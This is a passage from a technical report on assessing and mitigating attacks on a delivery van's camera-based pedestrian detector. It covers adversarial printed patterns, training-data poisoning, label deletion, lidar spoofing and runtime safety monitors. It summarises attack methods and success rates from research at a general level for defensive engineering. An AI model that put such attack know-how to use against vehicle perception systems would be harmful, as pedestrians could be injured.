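### Where the ratings fit learned components badly

The points measure an attacker's effort on the assumption that the attack then succeeds, but attacks on a detector succeed only some of the time. Breier and Hou deal with unreliable hardware attacks by counting the repeated attempts as elapsed time, and the van's developers can do the same. Suppose the copied pattern hides a pedestrian for a whole approach once in 1,000 approaches, and the van approaches someone standing beside the pattern 20 times a day. The attacker needs about 693 approaches for an even chance of success, since 0.999^693 is about 0.5. That takes about 35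 days, which is worth 17 points instead of 1, so the sum rises from 2 to 18 and the risk falls from 5 to 4. If the pattern works once in 20 approaches, the attacker reaches an even chance within a day and the risk stays at 5. The calculation treats approaches as independent, which overstates the attacker's effort if one kind of light or clothing makes the pattern work every time.

Even this small improvement disappears if ten vans with the same weights use the street, because the 693 approaches then take three and a half days and the risk is 5 again. The risk matrix does not account for fleet size, because "severe" is the highest impact whether the pattern can kill one person or fifty. EVITA's severity scale does have a higher class for deaths involving several vehicles. Breier and Hou keep the standard's impact scale but ask for stronger evidence when an attack extends beyond one vehicle.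 For a major or severe impact, they require test results rather than a supplier's summary. Their approach suits the van better than adding a sixth risk value would, since a risk of 5 already requires action.

Transfer between models makes the points for knowledge unreliable. The expert who needs only a month scores 18. If the developers treat their weights as strictly confidential and give knowledge 11 points instead of 3, the sum becomes 26 and the risk falls from 4 to 2. But the expert may not need the weights, because a pattern developed on a public network sometimes works on a private one. Breier and Hou count knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs protected information and cannot get it from another unit of the same type. For a detector, that evidence would be a test showing that patterns made without the weights fail. Wang and colleagues' results suggest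 that many of these patterns would fail, but not all.

Exposure causes the most serious mismatch. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* reports that the German car industry association has compiled statistics on driving situations to help analysts choose an exposure class. Nobody has such statistics for printed patterns, and an attacker would not follow them anyway.

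*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a way of limiting accidental risk that separates the probability of dangerous conditions from the probability that the vehicle behaves dangerously in them. Suppose one approach in 10,000 happens to have a confusing advertisement behind the pedestrian, and the detector misses her in 5 per cent of those cases. That gives 5 misses in a million approaches, which the developers might accept. If an attacker puts the advertisement up at a crossing, the first probability rises to 1 there. The van then misses pedestrians in front of the advertisement in 5 per cent of approaches, 10,000 times as often as before.

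The developers should therefore rate exposure in the HARA for the ordinary driving situation, a pedestrian at a crossing, without considering the attacker. Some descriptions of HARA, such as the one in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), make this harder by defining exposure as the frequency of the hazard itself. *SAFARI* reports that the standard defines it as the probability of encountering the operational situation. This definition fits better because analysts can estimate how often the van meets pedestrians without guessing how many people want to attack it.

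### Whether rough ratings are good enough

One reply to these criticisms is that a rating only has to rank threats, so a risk of 4 need not be twice a risk of 2. Pavlitska and colleagues defend their analysis this way, saying that it was deliberately qualitative and meant to identify areas that deserve closer investigation.

For example, software by Yang and colleagues, which builds attack trees with large language models, rated 101 threat scenarios for a vehicle network. They consider a risk of 3 or more worth checking by penetration testing, in which testers try to carry out the attack. Only 37 scenarios reached that level. Even rough ratings save a company a lot of work if they reliably separate the scenarios worth testing from the rest.

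Ratings can be unreliable because they depend on the attacker the analyst has in mind. With a threshold of 3, the van's developers would test the printed pattern if they imagined someone copying it, but skip it if they imagined an expert with six months available. Breier and Hou cite a supplier's report that the attack-potential method produces inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. The method is defensible only when everyone rates the same attacker under the same assumptions. The developers should therefore agree on the attacker and assumptions before rating threats, and test any threat whose rating would cross the threshold if one factor changed plausibly.

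Developers can compare some attacks without assigning points. If one attack requires no more than another on any of the five factors, it is at least as feasible, whatever numbers the company uses. If it also does at least as much damage, its risk is at least as high. For example, an attacker could stop the van with an elaborate pattern that the detector mistakes for a person, or with a life-size cardboard figure. The figure takes less time and skill and stops the van just as well. The developers can therefore deal with the figure first and return to the pattern if their defence works only against cardboard.

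Measuring risk would be better than relying on judgement, but researchers have made little progress on it. In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) test a model in defined scenarios and combine the damage in each with the scenario's likelihood. This works for rain or sensor noise, but assessing an attack this way requires knowing how likely it is, which nobody does.

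In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) measured an attack directly. They planted a backdoor in a road-sign classifier by poisoning half its training images, and its accuracy fell from 94 to 6 per cent. The attack took 21 steps, about 17 minutes and an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card. Schröder and Breier found no sound way to combine steps, seconds and memory into one value for effort, so they report them separately. Their damage score is also hard to interpret. They say that the score, 4.62, comes from inverting and adding the performance measures, but the four measures they print could add up to at most 4. The 17 minutes also exclude getting access to half of somebody's training data, which is the hard part. For the van, the ordinal ratings are still more practical, provided that a test replaces the guess for any threat that scores 3 or more.

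### Accident or attack

The same failure can have an accidental or a deliberate cause, and different standards cover different causes. ISO 26262 covers faults, in which a part does something its designers did not intend. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, because the design is not good enough for the situation even though every part works as designed. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

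| What goes wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| A weight changes in memory | A hardware fault (ISO 26262) | An attacker flips the bits |
| The detector is too slow | A software bug (ISO 26262) | An attacker creates a scene that takes unusually long to process |
| The detector misses a person beside a pattern | An advertisement happens to confuse it (ISO 21448) | An attacker puts the pattern there |
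| The detector misses people half behind cars | Annotators overlooked them (ISO 21448) | An annotator deleted their boxes |

Schröder and Breier mention attacks that change a model by flipping bits in the memory that holds its parameters, so the first row is more plausible than it may seem.

The van's developers analyse a failure under ISO 26262 if some part departed from its design, and under ISO 21448 if not. They have no complete specification of a pedestrian, so they can seldom call a missed pedestrian a departure from the design. A miss therefore usually falls under ISO 21448 unless they find a bug or broken hardware. The choice of standard affects the remedy more than the rating, because ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out. A fault needs a repair, while an insufficient detector may need more training data or a narrower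 operational design domain.

Whatever the answer, the developers then ask whether someone could cause the same failure on purpose. If so, they also enter it in the TARA. The two entries should share one damage scenario, so that a pedestrian's death is not rated S3 in one document and moderate in the other. The rest of each rating stays separate. The safety engineer estimates how often the failure will happen, and the security engineer estimates how hard it is to cause.

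Neither the safety engineer nor the security engineer should close an entry because the other has one. Suppose that during a trial the van misses a pedestrian standing beside a poster, which is an ordinary shoe advertisement. The safety engineer may decide that such posters are rare enough to accept. For the security engineer, the trial has revealed a pattern that can make the van miss a pedestrian, and anyone can have a copy printed. The elapsed time for an attack drops to a day, the expertise required drops to a layman's, and the risk to be treated is 5.

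## Writing requirements that can be tested

A risk of 5 requires action, so the van's developers start writing a requirement against the printed pattern. Their first draft is "The detector shall be robust to attack." Nobody can test this, because it doesn't define what counts as an attack or a failure. If a tester holds a board in front of a pedestrian and the detector misses her, the developers can object that no camera sees through wood. If the tester tries ten published patterns and the detector withstands them all, a critic can still object that another pattern might work.

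Published examples have the same weakness. Pavlitska and colleagues list "avoid perception errors" as a security goal, which helps organise a threat analysis but gives a tester nothing to measure. In the SecMLOps framework, Zhang and colleagues want developers to capture all system activities "sufficiently" for complete traceability, but two auditors could disagree about what is sufficient.

### The parts of a testable requirement

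*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues that developers should cover performance and robustness in the same safety requirements. Each requirement should state a level of performance and the operating conditions in which it must hold. A security requirement can have the same form, with an attacker added to the conditions.

| Part | What can go wrong without it | The van's version |
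|---|---|---|
| Attacker class | One tester imagines a vandal, another a former employee with the weights | An expert with a month to spend, who knows which public network the developers started from but has neither the weights nor access to the van |
| Permitted change to the scene | The tester hides the pedestrian behind a board | One printed sheet of up to 2 m², anywhere the public can go, that leaves the pedestrian in full view |
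| Operating conditions | The developers test only at noon in summer | The whole operational design domain (ODD), with daylight and street lighting tested separately |
| Outcome | One tester counts every missed frame, another only collisions | No detection early enough for the van to stop |
| Threshold | A single success condemns the detector, or no number of successes does | A maximum share of approaches |
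| Method of verification | The developers choose the easiest evidence | Approaches on a closed track, with the van's own camera and patterns made to deceive its detector |

The requirement assumes an expert attacker, even though the developers rated the risk by the effort of someone who copies a pattern. A vandal's copy works as well as the original, so the detector has to withstand any pattern the expert could have designed. An attacker who extracts the weights from a scrapped van is more capable and has to be covered by a separate requirement, probably one that relies more on the lidar.

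Testing each kind of lighting separately prevents a good result in one from hiding a bad result in another. Suppose a pattern never works by day but hides the pedestrian in 2 per cent of approaches under street lighting. A test with equal numbers of approaches in each would give an overall rate of 1 per cent, but an attacker who waits until dark would succeed in 2 per cent.

### How long the detector has

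The outcome depends on the stopping distance. The developers' earlier estimates ignored delays and assumed good brakes. For the requirement they use more cautious figures, with 0.5 s between the camera recording a frame and the brakes taking effect, and a deceleration of 4 m/s²:

- distance before braking: 8.33 × 0.5 = 4.2 m
- distance while braking: 8.33² / (2 × 4) = 8.7 m
- total: 12.9 m, or about 13 m

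If a pedestrian is first visible at 30 m, the van therefore has about 17 m in which to detect her. It covers that distance in about 2 seconds, or 20 frames. The van brakes at the first detection, so an approach fails if the detector misses her in all 20 frames.

With the same delay and brakes, the van would still be travelling at about 20 km/h when it hit a woman who stepped out 9 m ahead, even if the detector found her in the first frame. The requirement cannot protect her, and the first security goal covers only people whom the van would otherwise have avoided. Protecting her is the safety engineer's job, and one option is to lower the speed limit beside parked cars.

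The developers still have to define what counts as a detection. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example in which "identify a pedestrian" becomes a requirement that the network's bounding boxes be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. For the van, a box's effect on the planner matters more than its exact size. A report counts as a detection only if it makes the planner brake for the pedestrian, so a box that places her on the far pavement does not count.

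### Why a limit on missed frames is not enough

If misses were independent, a detector that missed 10 per cent of frames would have a probability of 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, of missing a pedestrian in all 20 frames. A developer who relied only on this calculation would conclude that no further protection was necessary.

But a second detector could also miss 10 per cent of frames by missing every frame in one approach out of ten and none in the other nine. A per-frame miss rate of 10 per cent therefore guarantees only that the detector fails in no more than one approach in ten. A printed pattern tends to cause runs of misses, as in the second detector, so the threshold has to apply to the whole approach.

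*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, sets testable limits on missed pedestrians. The detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 m. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences from a camera with the van's frame rate, it may not miss any pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image. The second rule limits runs of misses, but the 99 per cent is calculated over all sequences together. A detector that failed every time someone stood beside a printed pattern could still pass if fewer than 1 per cent of the test sequences contained the pattern.

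### Choosing the threshold

If a requirement limits the probability that an attack makes the van miss a pedestrian, as safety engineers limit the probability of accidents, a detector with no resistance to attack could satisfy it. That probability is the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability of a miss during one. If the developers guess that one approach in a million involves an attack, a detector that always fails under attack would have a failure probability of one in a million, which is within a limit of one in 100,000.

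Track tests cannot check a guess about how likely an attack is, and the guess can suddenly become wrong if someone publishes an attack pattern that works. The developers should therefore set a threshold for the approaches in which an attack of the stated class takes place. This still accounts for likelihood, because the feasibility ratings already helped them decide which attackers to write requirements for.

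To find a number, the developers assume that a pattern could stay up for a week before someone removes it. Ten vans each approach a person beside it 20 times a day, which makes 1,400 approaches in the week. If the developers accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of a collision during that week, a van may hit the person in at most one approach in 140,000. The licensing authority would have to agree to the 1 in 100 figure, because it cannot be calculated.

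A rate of one failure in 140,000 approaches is too low to confirm on a test track, so the developers divide the limit between two parts of the van. The detector is allowed to fail in 1 approach in 100, and the lidar and emergency brake in 1 in 1,400 of the approaches where the detector has already failed. Because the second rate is limited to those approaches, the two can be multiplied. The developers could not use a lidar failure rate from ordinary driving, because that would assume that the sensors fail independently. EASA's *Concept Paper*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, also tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

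Assuming that misses were independent from frame to frame would have made the lidar appear unnecessary. A detector that missed 55 per cent of frames would then meet the limit of one in 140,000 on its own, since its chance of missing 20 frames in a row would be 0.55²⁰, or about one in 156,000.

The developers can now write the requirement in full:

> **R1.** The attacker is an expert with one month who knows which public network the developers started from but has neither the detector's weights nor access to the van. The attacker may place one printed sheet of up to 2 m² anywhere the public can go, leaving the pedestrian in full view. With the most effective sheet that testers can make within these limits, the detector shall fail in at most 1 in 100 approaches at 30 km/h. An approach fails if the pedestrian is visible from 30 m and the detector has not reported her by the time the van is 13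 m away. This 1-in-100 limit applies separately to each lighting condition in the ODD. Testers shall demonstrate compliance with 95 per cent confidence on a closed track, using the van's own camera.

The limit applies to the most effective sheet because an attacker would choose that one, and an average over several sheets would obscure how well it works. Sign attacks on production cars had a low average success rate, even though two of them worked in every run.

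### From system safety to model metrics

Model developers usually report metrics such as recall, the share of real pedestrians that a detector finds. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite work showing that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation. Safety standards have offered little guidance on how such metrics relate to safety, because they traditionally assign failure probabilities to hardware and rely on careful development for software.

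In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a performance requirement for a neural network that detects No Entry signs during aircraft taxiing so that the system can warn the crew. Pai starts with the safety objective for the warning, then uses a fault tree (a diagram of the failures that could lead to a wrong or missing warning) to allocate part of the permitted risk to the network. The network and the software that confirms its detections may miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

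The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software confirms the sign if at least 6 contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of missing it altogether is

P = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. P reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings P down to about 5 in 100,000.

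Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent. Pai defends the independence assumption for setting requirements but not for verifying them, so testers have to use realistic sequences. For example, a network that misses every image of one sign in ten meets the requirement on p but misses a sign in 10 per cent of taxi operations, 500 times the limit. Testers would discover this only by checking the limit on whole operations, which Pai keeps as a requirement.

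The confirmation rule also helps an attacker, who has to spoil only 7 of 12 images, compared with all 20 on the van. Pai assumes that the images contain no adversarial changes, and suggests that later work could reserve part of the permitted error for robustness failures, perhaps based on how often abnormal inputs occur. That could work for glare, but for attacks it would again require guessing how often they happen.

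EASA sets out a longer method as an example under objective SA-01, which asks applicants to carry out a safety assessment that covers the peculiarities of machine learning. The nine steps are:

1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it.
2. List the ways in which the component can fail, such as missing a pedestrian.
3. Choose metrics and provisional thresholds.
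4. Work out how the metrics translate into a probability of failure.
5. Estimate how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it, and add a margin to the metrics.
6. Recalculate the probability of failure with that margin.
7. Account for later processing, such as a tracker that bridges missed frames.
8. Find the conditions in which errors are unusually frequent, and reduce their effect.
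9. Write the safety requirements.

EASA notes that the errors in this calculation are averages and that applicants should account for this. An attacker looks for inputs that cause errors far above the average. The estimate in step 5 also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the development data, but a sheet printed to deceive the detector does not. Pai's version of the estimate needs at least 26,393 independent images, but ten times as many ordinary street scenes would still not show how the detector responds to such a sheet. Step 8 is the most useful for security, because the conditions in which the model is already weak are a good place for an attacker to start.

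EASA covers attacks under separate objectives. It asks applicants to identify risks such as evasion and poisoning, document how they will reduce those risks, and verify that the measures work. The van's developers should also keep the results of R1 out of the failure probability in step 6, because including them would require an attack rate.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, offer a template close to R1, with places for the context, a condition, a metric, an acceptance limit, the number of inputs over which to measure the metric, a probability of failure and a level of confidence. They apply it to a car that keeps to the centre of its lane at 31 m/s. The perception system's estimate of the car's position in the lane may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 consecutive frames. The template has no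 separate place for an attacker, but developers can include one in the condition.

The case study also shows that a numerical requirement can depend partly on judgement. The researchers allow for errors that persist from frame to frame and calculate that the lane detector must be right in at least 97.3 per cent of cases. After considering other safeguards and test results, they lower the requirement to 88.9 per cent, which permits about four times as many errors. They leave the full derivation to later work. If the van's developers relax a requirement in this way, they should record the reason beside the number, because an attacker may be able to defeat the safeguard that justified the change.

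Shahbeigi and colleagues add that some inputs make a model fail every time, and that developers must eliminate such failures because a low probability does not make them acceptable. This is a reasonable objection to R1. If the sheet succeeds in only 1 approach in 100, but always when the sun is low on the left, an attacker can wait for that hour and succeed every time. Developers should therefore correct any failure that testers can reproduce by repeating its conditions, even if the model meets R1's overall limit.

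### Data, supply chain and the rest of the van

R1 does not cover deleted labels or a swapped weights file. The next table adds requirements for these threats and assigns each one to the component, the pipeline that produces it, or the surrounding system on the van. The goals are the three the developers agreed with stakeholders: (1) no collisions caused by an attacker, (2) no stops caused by deception, and (3) no reading of or tampering with recordings.

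| No. | Requirement | Allocated to | Goal | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Training starts only if every image and the supplier's network match a signed record of their origin and later changes | Pipeline | 1, 2 | Add an unrecorded image, then alter a recorded one |
| R3 | A change to an approved label takes effect only after one of the developers' own engineers accepts it | Pipeline | 1, 2 | Delete a box from an annotator's account |
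| R4 | The van installs weights only if their signature is valid and their version number is higher than the current one | Surrounding system | 1, 2 | Offer an altered file, then last year's signed file |
| R5 | The detector receives a frame only if it comes from the van's own camera, is next in sequence and is less than 0.1 s old | Surrounding system | 1, 2 | Replay old frames of an empty street |
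| R6 | An encrypted copy of every saved recording reaches a server within 60 s, and nobody can delete it without two investigators' approval | Surrounding system | 3 | Wipe the van's storage after 60 s, then try to read and delete the copy |
| R7 | The detector finishes every frame within 0.1 s, or the van starts its fallback | Component and surrounding system | 1 | Show the detector the slowest images that testers can construct |

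R2 covers the pretrained network because Zhang and colleagues require developers to validate every external model before integrating it. A signed record would reveal that someone had replaced the supplier's file, but developers need a separate test to detect a backdoor that was already in the network when the supplier delivered it. ISO's document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles defines a separate life cycle for data sets, including requirements, design, verification and maintenance. R2 could be one of those requirements.

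R3 stops an annotator from deleting a box after approval, but not from leaving it out initially. To detect omissions, the developers can mix in images for which they already know the correct boxes. This would expose an annotator who often omits people half hidden behind cars, unless that annotator recognises the test images.

The version number in R4 prevents an attacker from loading old weights that have valid signatures. It would also prevent the developers from reverting a faulty update, so they need a procedure for re-signing the older weights under a new version number. R5 protects only the camera cable, so an attacker could still tamper with the scene in the street.

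R6 requires a copy because the third goal forbids deletion. If the log only showed that entries were missing, investigators would know that someone had destroyed evidence but could not recover it. EASA similarly asks applicants to decide which data to record for monitoring safety in service and to protect the integrity of those data. Someone could still destroy the van's computer before the copy arrives, which can take up to a minute.

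R7 sets a time limit because each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 0.83 m to the stopping distance and uses up one of the 20 frames. Testers have to construct images that take as long as possible to process, because an average measured on ordinary streets would not include the scene an attacker might build.

Each link to a goal needs a reason. Shahbeigi and colleagues put a reference to the justification beside each link in their table. For example, the van's developers could write beside R4 that anyone who can replace the weights can make the detector ignore every pedestrian.

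The developers should also use the table to check that the requirements cover each goal. The second goal is only partly covered, because R2 to R5 stop tampering but someone could still stop the van with a life-size cardboard figure. The developers cannot require the detector to ignore convincing figures, because it might ignore people too. They can require the van to alert a remote operator after standing still for 30 seconds, and the operator to decide within two minutes whether it can drive on. This limits the delay but does not prevent the stop, so the developers have to tell stakeholders that they can meet the second goal only in part.

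### Common faults in specifications

Experience with ordinary security products shows where specifications fail. *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (Patel, 2026) classifies problems that recur when laboratories evaluate products such as routers under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Patel draws on public records and work as an evaluator, and makes no claim about how often each problem occurs.

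One fault in a specification is to move difficult functions outside the boundary. For example, a manufacturer can declare that a company directory will handle authentication, so the laboratory assumes that this function works instead of testing it. Each decision may be reasonable, but after enough of them the evaluation covers very little. The van's specification would have this fault if it included the assumptions that the annotation contractor vets its staff and that the network supplier delivers clean weights. The developers should either turn such assumptions into requirements, as R2 and R3 partly do, or name someone who has agreed to take responsibility for them.

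A manufacturer may also promise something the product cannot do. If R1 allowed no failures with any printed sheet, no finite number of trials could confirm it, and a single failure would force the developers to abandon the van or rewrite the requirement under pressure. Patel recommends comparing the product with the requirements before the evaluation begins. The van's developers can do this by trying a few patterns on their detector before they commit to a threshold.

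Some tests also pass for the wrong reason. Patel explains that when a device refuses a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recorded traffic shows that the connection closed but not why. The van might reject an altered weights file only because its storage is full. The test for R4 therefore has to record the reason for the rejection and include a correctly signed new file of the same size, which the van must accept.

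Manufacturers often copy specifications from an earlier product, including outdated claims. Suppose the developers reuse R1 for a faster, 50 km/h van and change only the speed. With the same delay and brakes, the new van needs about 31 m to stop. A detector that reports all pedestrians before the van comes within 13 m of them would pass the test, even though the van could not stop in time for a pedestrian first visible at 30 m.

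## Designing the system to tolerate a deceived component

R1 allows an attacker's best printed sheet to hide a pedestrian from the detector in 1 approach in 100. In those approaches, the lidar and the emergency brake must stop the van, and they may fail at most once in 1,400. The developers could tighten R1 and harden the model so that it errs less often under attack, or they could focus on limiting the effects of its errors.

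### Hardening the model or limiting its errors

A hardened detector needs no extra hardware, and a van that is harder to fool stops less often. But hardening can make a model worse in ordinary driving, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tested their defences on street images. It is also hard to show that hardening has worked. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to prove properties of neural networks mathematically. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. A later comparison found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

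Developers can treat the network as untrustworthy from the start and limit the effects of its errors. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Developers then only have to prove properties of a small conventional component, and the proof can remain valid after the network is retrained. The approach requires extra hardware and a simple, safe behaviour to fall back on. It also reduces performance, because the vehicle will sometimes brake when the detector was right.

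The argument that the van will not hit anyone should rest on limiting the effects of the detector's errors. Hardening the detector is still worth some money, because fewer errors mean the fallback is triggered less often.

### A second sensor with different physics

A printed pattern can fool a camera without changing the distances that a lidar measures to the person beside it. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) gives some support for combining the two sensors, since simple lidar spoofing succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against some fusion algorithms. But when the researchers placed the false points along the camera's line of sight to a real object, so that the image seemed to confirm them, the attack compromised all eight algorithms they tried it on.

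Redundancy fails when the same cause can make both sensors fail. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a 3D-printed traffic cone whose shape misled the camera and lidar networks at the same time. When the attacker had full knowledge of the software, their objects had a success rate above 91 per cent on recorded driving scenes. In a simulator, a car running the Apollo driving software hit the cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The physical evidence is weaker because the test of both sensors together used a miniature set-up, where the object evaded them at 85 to 90 per cent of positions.

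The cone hid only itself, not a person standing next to it, so it does not break R1. It still reflected laser pulses, but the learned lidar network failed to recognise the reflections as an obstacle. The van's emergency brake instead follows a fixed rule and brakes for anything above a certain height in its path, so it might well have stopped the van. Roadside experiments by Sato and colleagues suggest that a laser that removes the reflections would defeat the fixed rule too.

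Shared training data can also undo redundancy. Suppose the developers replaced the fixed rule with a second neural network and saved labour by copying the boxes from the camera images onto the lidar data. An annotator who deleted the boxes around people half hidden behind cars would then teach both networks to ignore them. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear power plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. Different designs offer only limited protection, because Cao and colleagues' objects also fooled fusion algorithms about 75 per cent of the time when they had not been designed for those algorithms. If the van's lidar missed the pedestrian in 75 per cent of the approaches in which the detector missed her, the van would hit her in 1 approach in 133 under attack, instead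 of 1 in 140,000.

How the van combines its sensors also matters. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put dormant malware into a lidar and activated it with a light signal from about 30 m away. The vehicle's cameras were still working, but the vehicle drove into an obstacle that the lidar had stopped reporting, probably because the software relied more on the lidar for distances. The attack requires access to the sensor's supply or maintenance chain, which few people have. The van's developers can still apply the result by letting either the camera or the lidar trigger the brake, with neither able to override the other. The van then hits someone only if both sensors miss the person, but a false alarm from either can stop the van.

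### Checks over time and unfamiliar inputs

A plausibility check compares what the sensors report with what is physically possible. For example, a pedestrian cannot vanish in the middle of the road, so one who disappears from the detections there is probably still present. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated what happens without such a check. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the lidar detections for more than 0.4 s on a highway, the emergency brake treated it as a new object when it reappeared and braked 0.6 s late on average. The cars collided in 27.3 per cent of runs. Slowing down whenever the detections became unstable cut this to 9.4 per cent but increased journey times by 6.8 per cent.

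They also tried requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car braked, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. The van's developers have already rejected this kind of delay, and it is safer for the system to remember a detected person for a while than to wait for repeated detections before responding. The figures need some caution because the researchers inserted errors into the detections without reproducing any physical attack. Their brake was also meant to act only when the time to collision fell below 1.2 s, but it acted in 6.1 per cent of normal runs even though that time never fell below 1.6 s.

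An empty road still reflects some lidar pulses, so if a patch of road returns nothing, the van should treat it as unknown rather than clear. Wet asphalt can also return very little, so this check will slow the van on rainy days.

The developers could also add software that estimates whether an image is unlike the training data. But a network's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse on unfamiliar data, as *GURU* points out, and that is when the van needs them most. An attacker can also optimise a pattern to look familiar. The van can slow down when this software gives a warning, but the absence of a warning should never override the lidar.

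### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture dates from 2001 or earlier, and aerospace engineers call the same pattern runtime assurance. Nesti and colleagues describe three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that selects which controller is in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller need not do the same job as the learned one. For example, the van's emergency brake only has to prevent a collision, not deliver a parcel.

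The monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent harm. Engineers therefore define a recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback, starting now, avoids harm even with the longest delay and the weakest brakes they allow for. For a person standing in the road, the van's state is its distance d from her in metres and its speed v in metres per second. With the delay and deceleration behind R1, the recoverable set is

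d ≥ 0.5v + v²/8.

At 30 km/h the right-hand side is 12.9 m. If the monitor brakes only once the van is closer than that, it will brake too late, because it checks only once per lidar scan, or ten times a second. The van could be just over 12.9 m away at one check and 0.83 m closer at the next, and it would then hit her at about 9 km/h. The monitor therefore has to brake at 13.7 m, as soon as the next check might find the van outside the set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses the same rule in general form. The learned controller's action goes ahead only if the predicted next state stays inside a certified set, and otherwise the backup acts.

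A short formula is enough for the van because it only brakes in a straight line. For more complicated machines, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes three options, which trade computing time against caution. Engineers can derive switching conditions in advance, store a fixed approximation of the set, or have the machine prove each step safe while it runs. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes a weakness in filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre: they evaluate the normal controller only by whether the backup would still work. If the van's planner has set a path around a parked car, the monitor may brake anyway because braking alone would no longer be enough.

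Nesti and colleagues also separate the two controllers on the computer. The neural network runs under Linux, while the sensors, the monitor, the safe controller and the actuators belong to an isolated part with its own operating system. An intruder who takes over the Linux side cannot directly switch off the brake, and a network that misses its deadline triggers the fallback, as R7 requires.

The monitor also decides when to hand control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this only once the system is safe and stable. Under that rule, the van cannot release its brakes just because the detections have stopped, which is the flaw the STPA-Sec analysis found. It should release them only when the lidar measures road surface where the person had been and the camera detects nobody there.

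All this assumes that d is correct. If someone deceives the lidar, the monitor can classify the van as inside the recoverable set until it crashes. A proof about the brake therefore depends on evidence that the sensor triggering it is reliable. Even ordinary emergency brakes need such evidence, since Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60 per cent of the time.

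### Learned controllers in drones

A safety layer can prevent a poor learned controller from doing harm without enabling it to do its job. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a network steered a drone through mazes while a safety layer corrected its commands. On one maze, the network accelerated towards a turn, the layer braked, and the drone reached its goal. Without the layer, the drone hit the wall using the same weights. Across the mazes, however, fewer flights reached the goal with the layer than without it. With an untrained network, every flight without the layer hit a wall. Adding the layer prevented all contact, but no flight reached the goal.

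Researchers have tried to reduce this loss. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flew a real drone through a canyon while unknown disturbances pushed it off course. Their software learned the disturbances during the flight and relaxed its limits accordingly, without loss of safety. The test did not include an attacker, and one who could falsify the measurements used for learning might cause the software to relax its limits too far. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) avoids corrections by restricting the network to a library of certified controllers, but demonstrates this only for hovering.

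In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones whose learned controllers adjust their speed to stay 100 m apart, while an attacker falsified their satellite positions. They tested two filters. The first overrode unsafe commands and made almost no difference. The second left the commands alone but changed the controller's input to make the other drones appear as close as the possible position error allowed, which cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. Zongo and Wei think the overrides had little effect because they looked only one step ahead and disrupted longer manoeuvres that the controller had learned.

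This is weak evidence against an emergency brake, because the override tested could change a drone's speed by only about 2.6 m/s at a time. Overriding also offers a guarantee that an authority can check, whereas the input filter depends on the learned controller reacting well. With the filter on but no attack, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. Over 100 episodes, that is a rise from about two to eight, and chance may explain part of it. If these figures are accurate, a filter left on permanently prevents more near-collisions than it causes only if positions are wrong in more than about a fifth of episodes.

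### Safety nets

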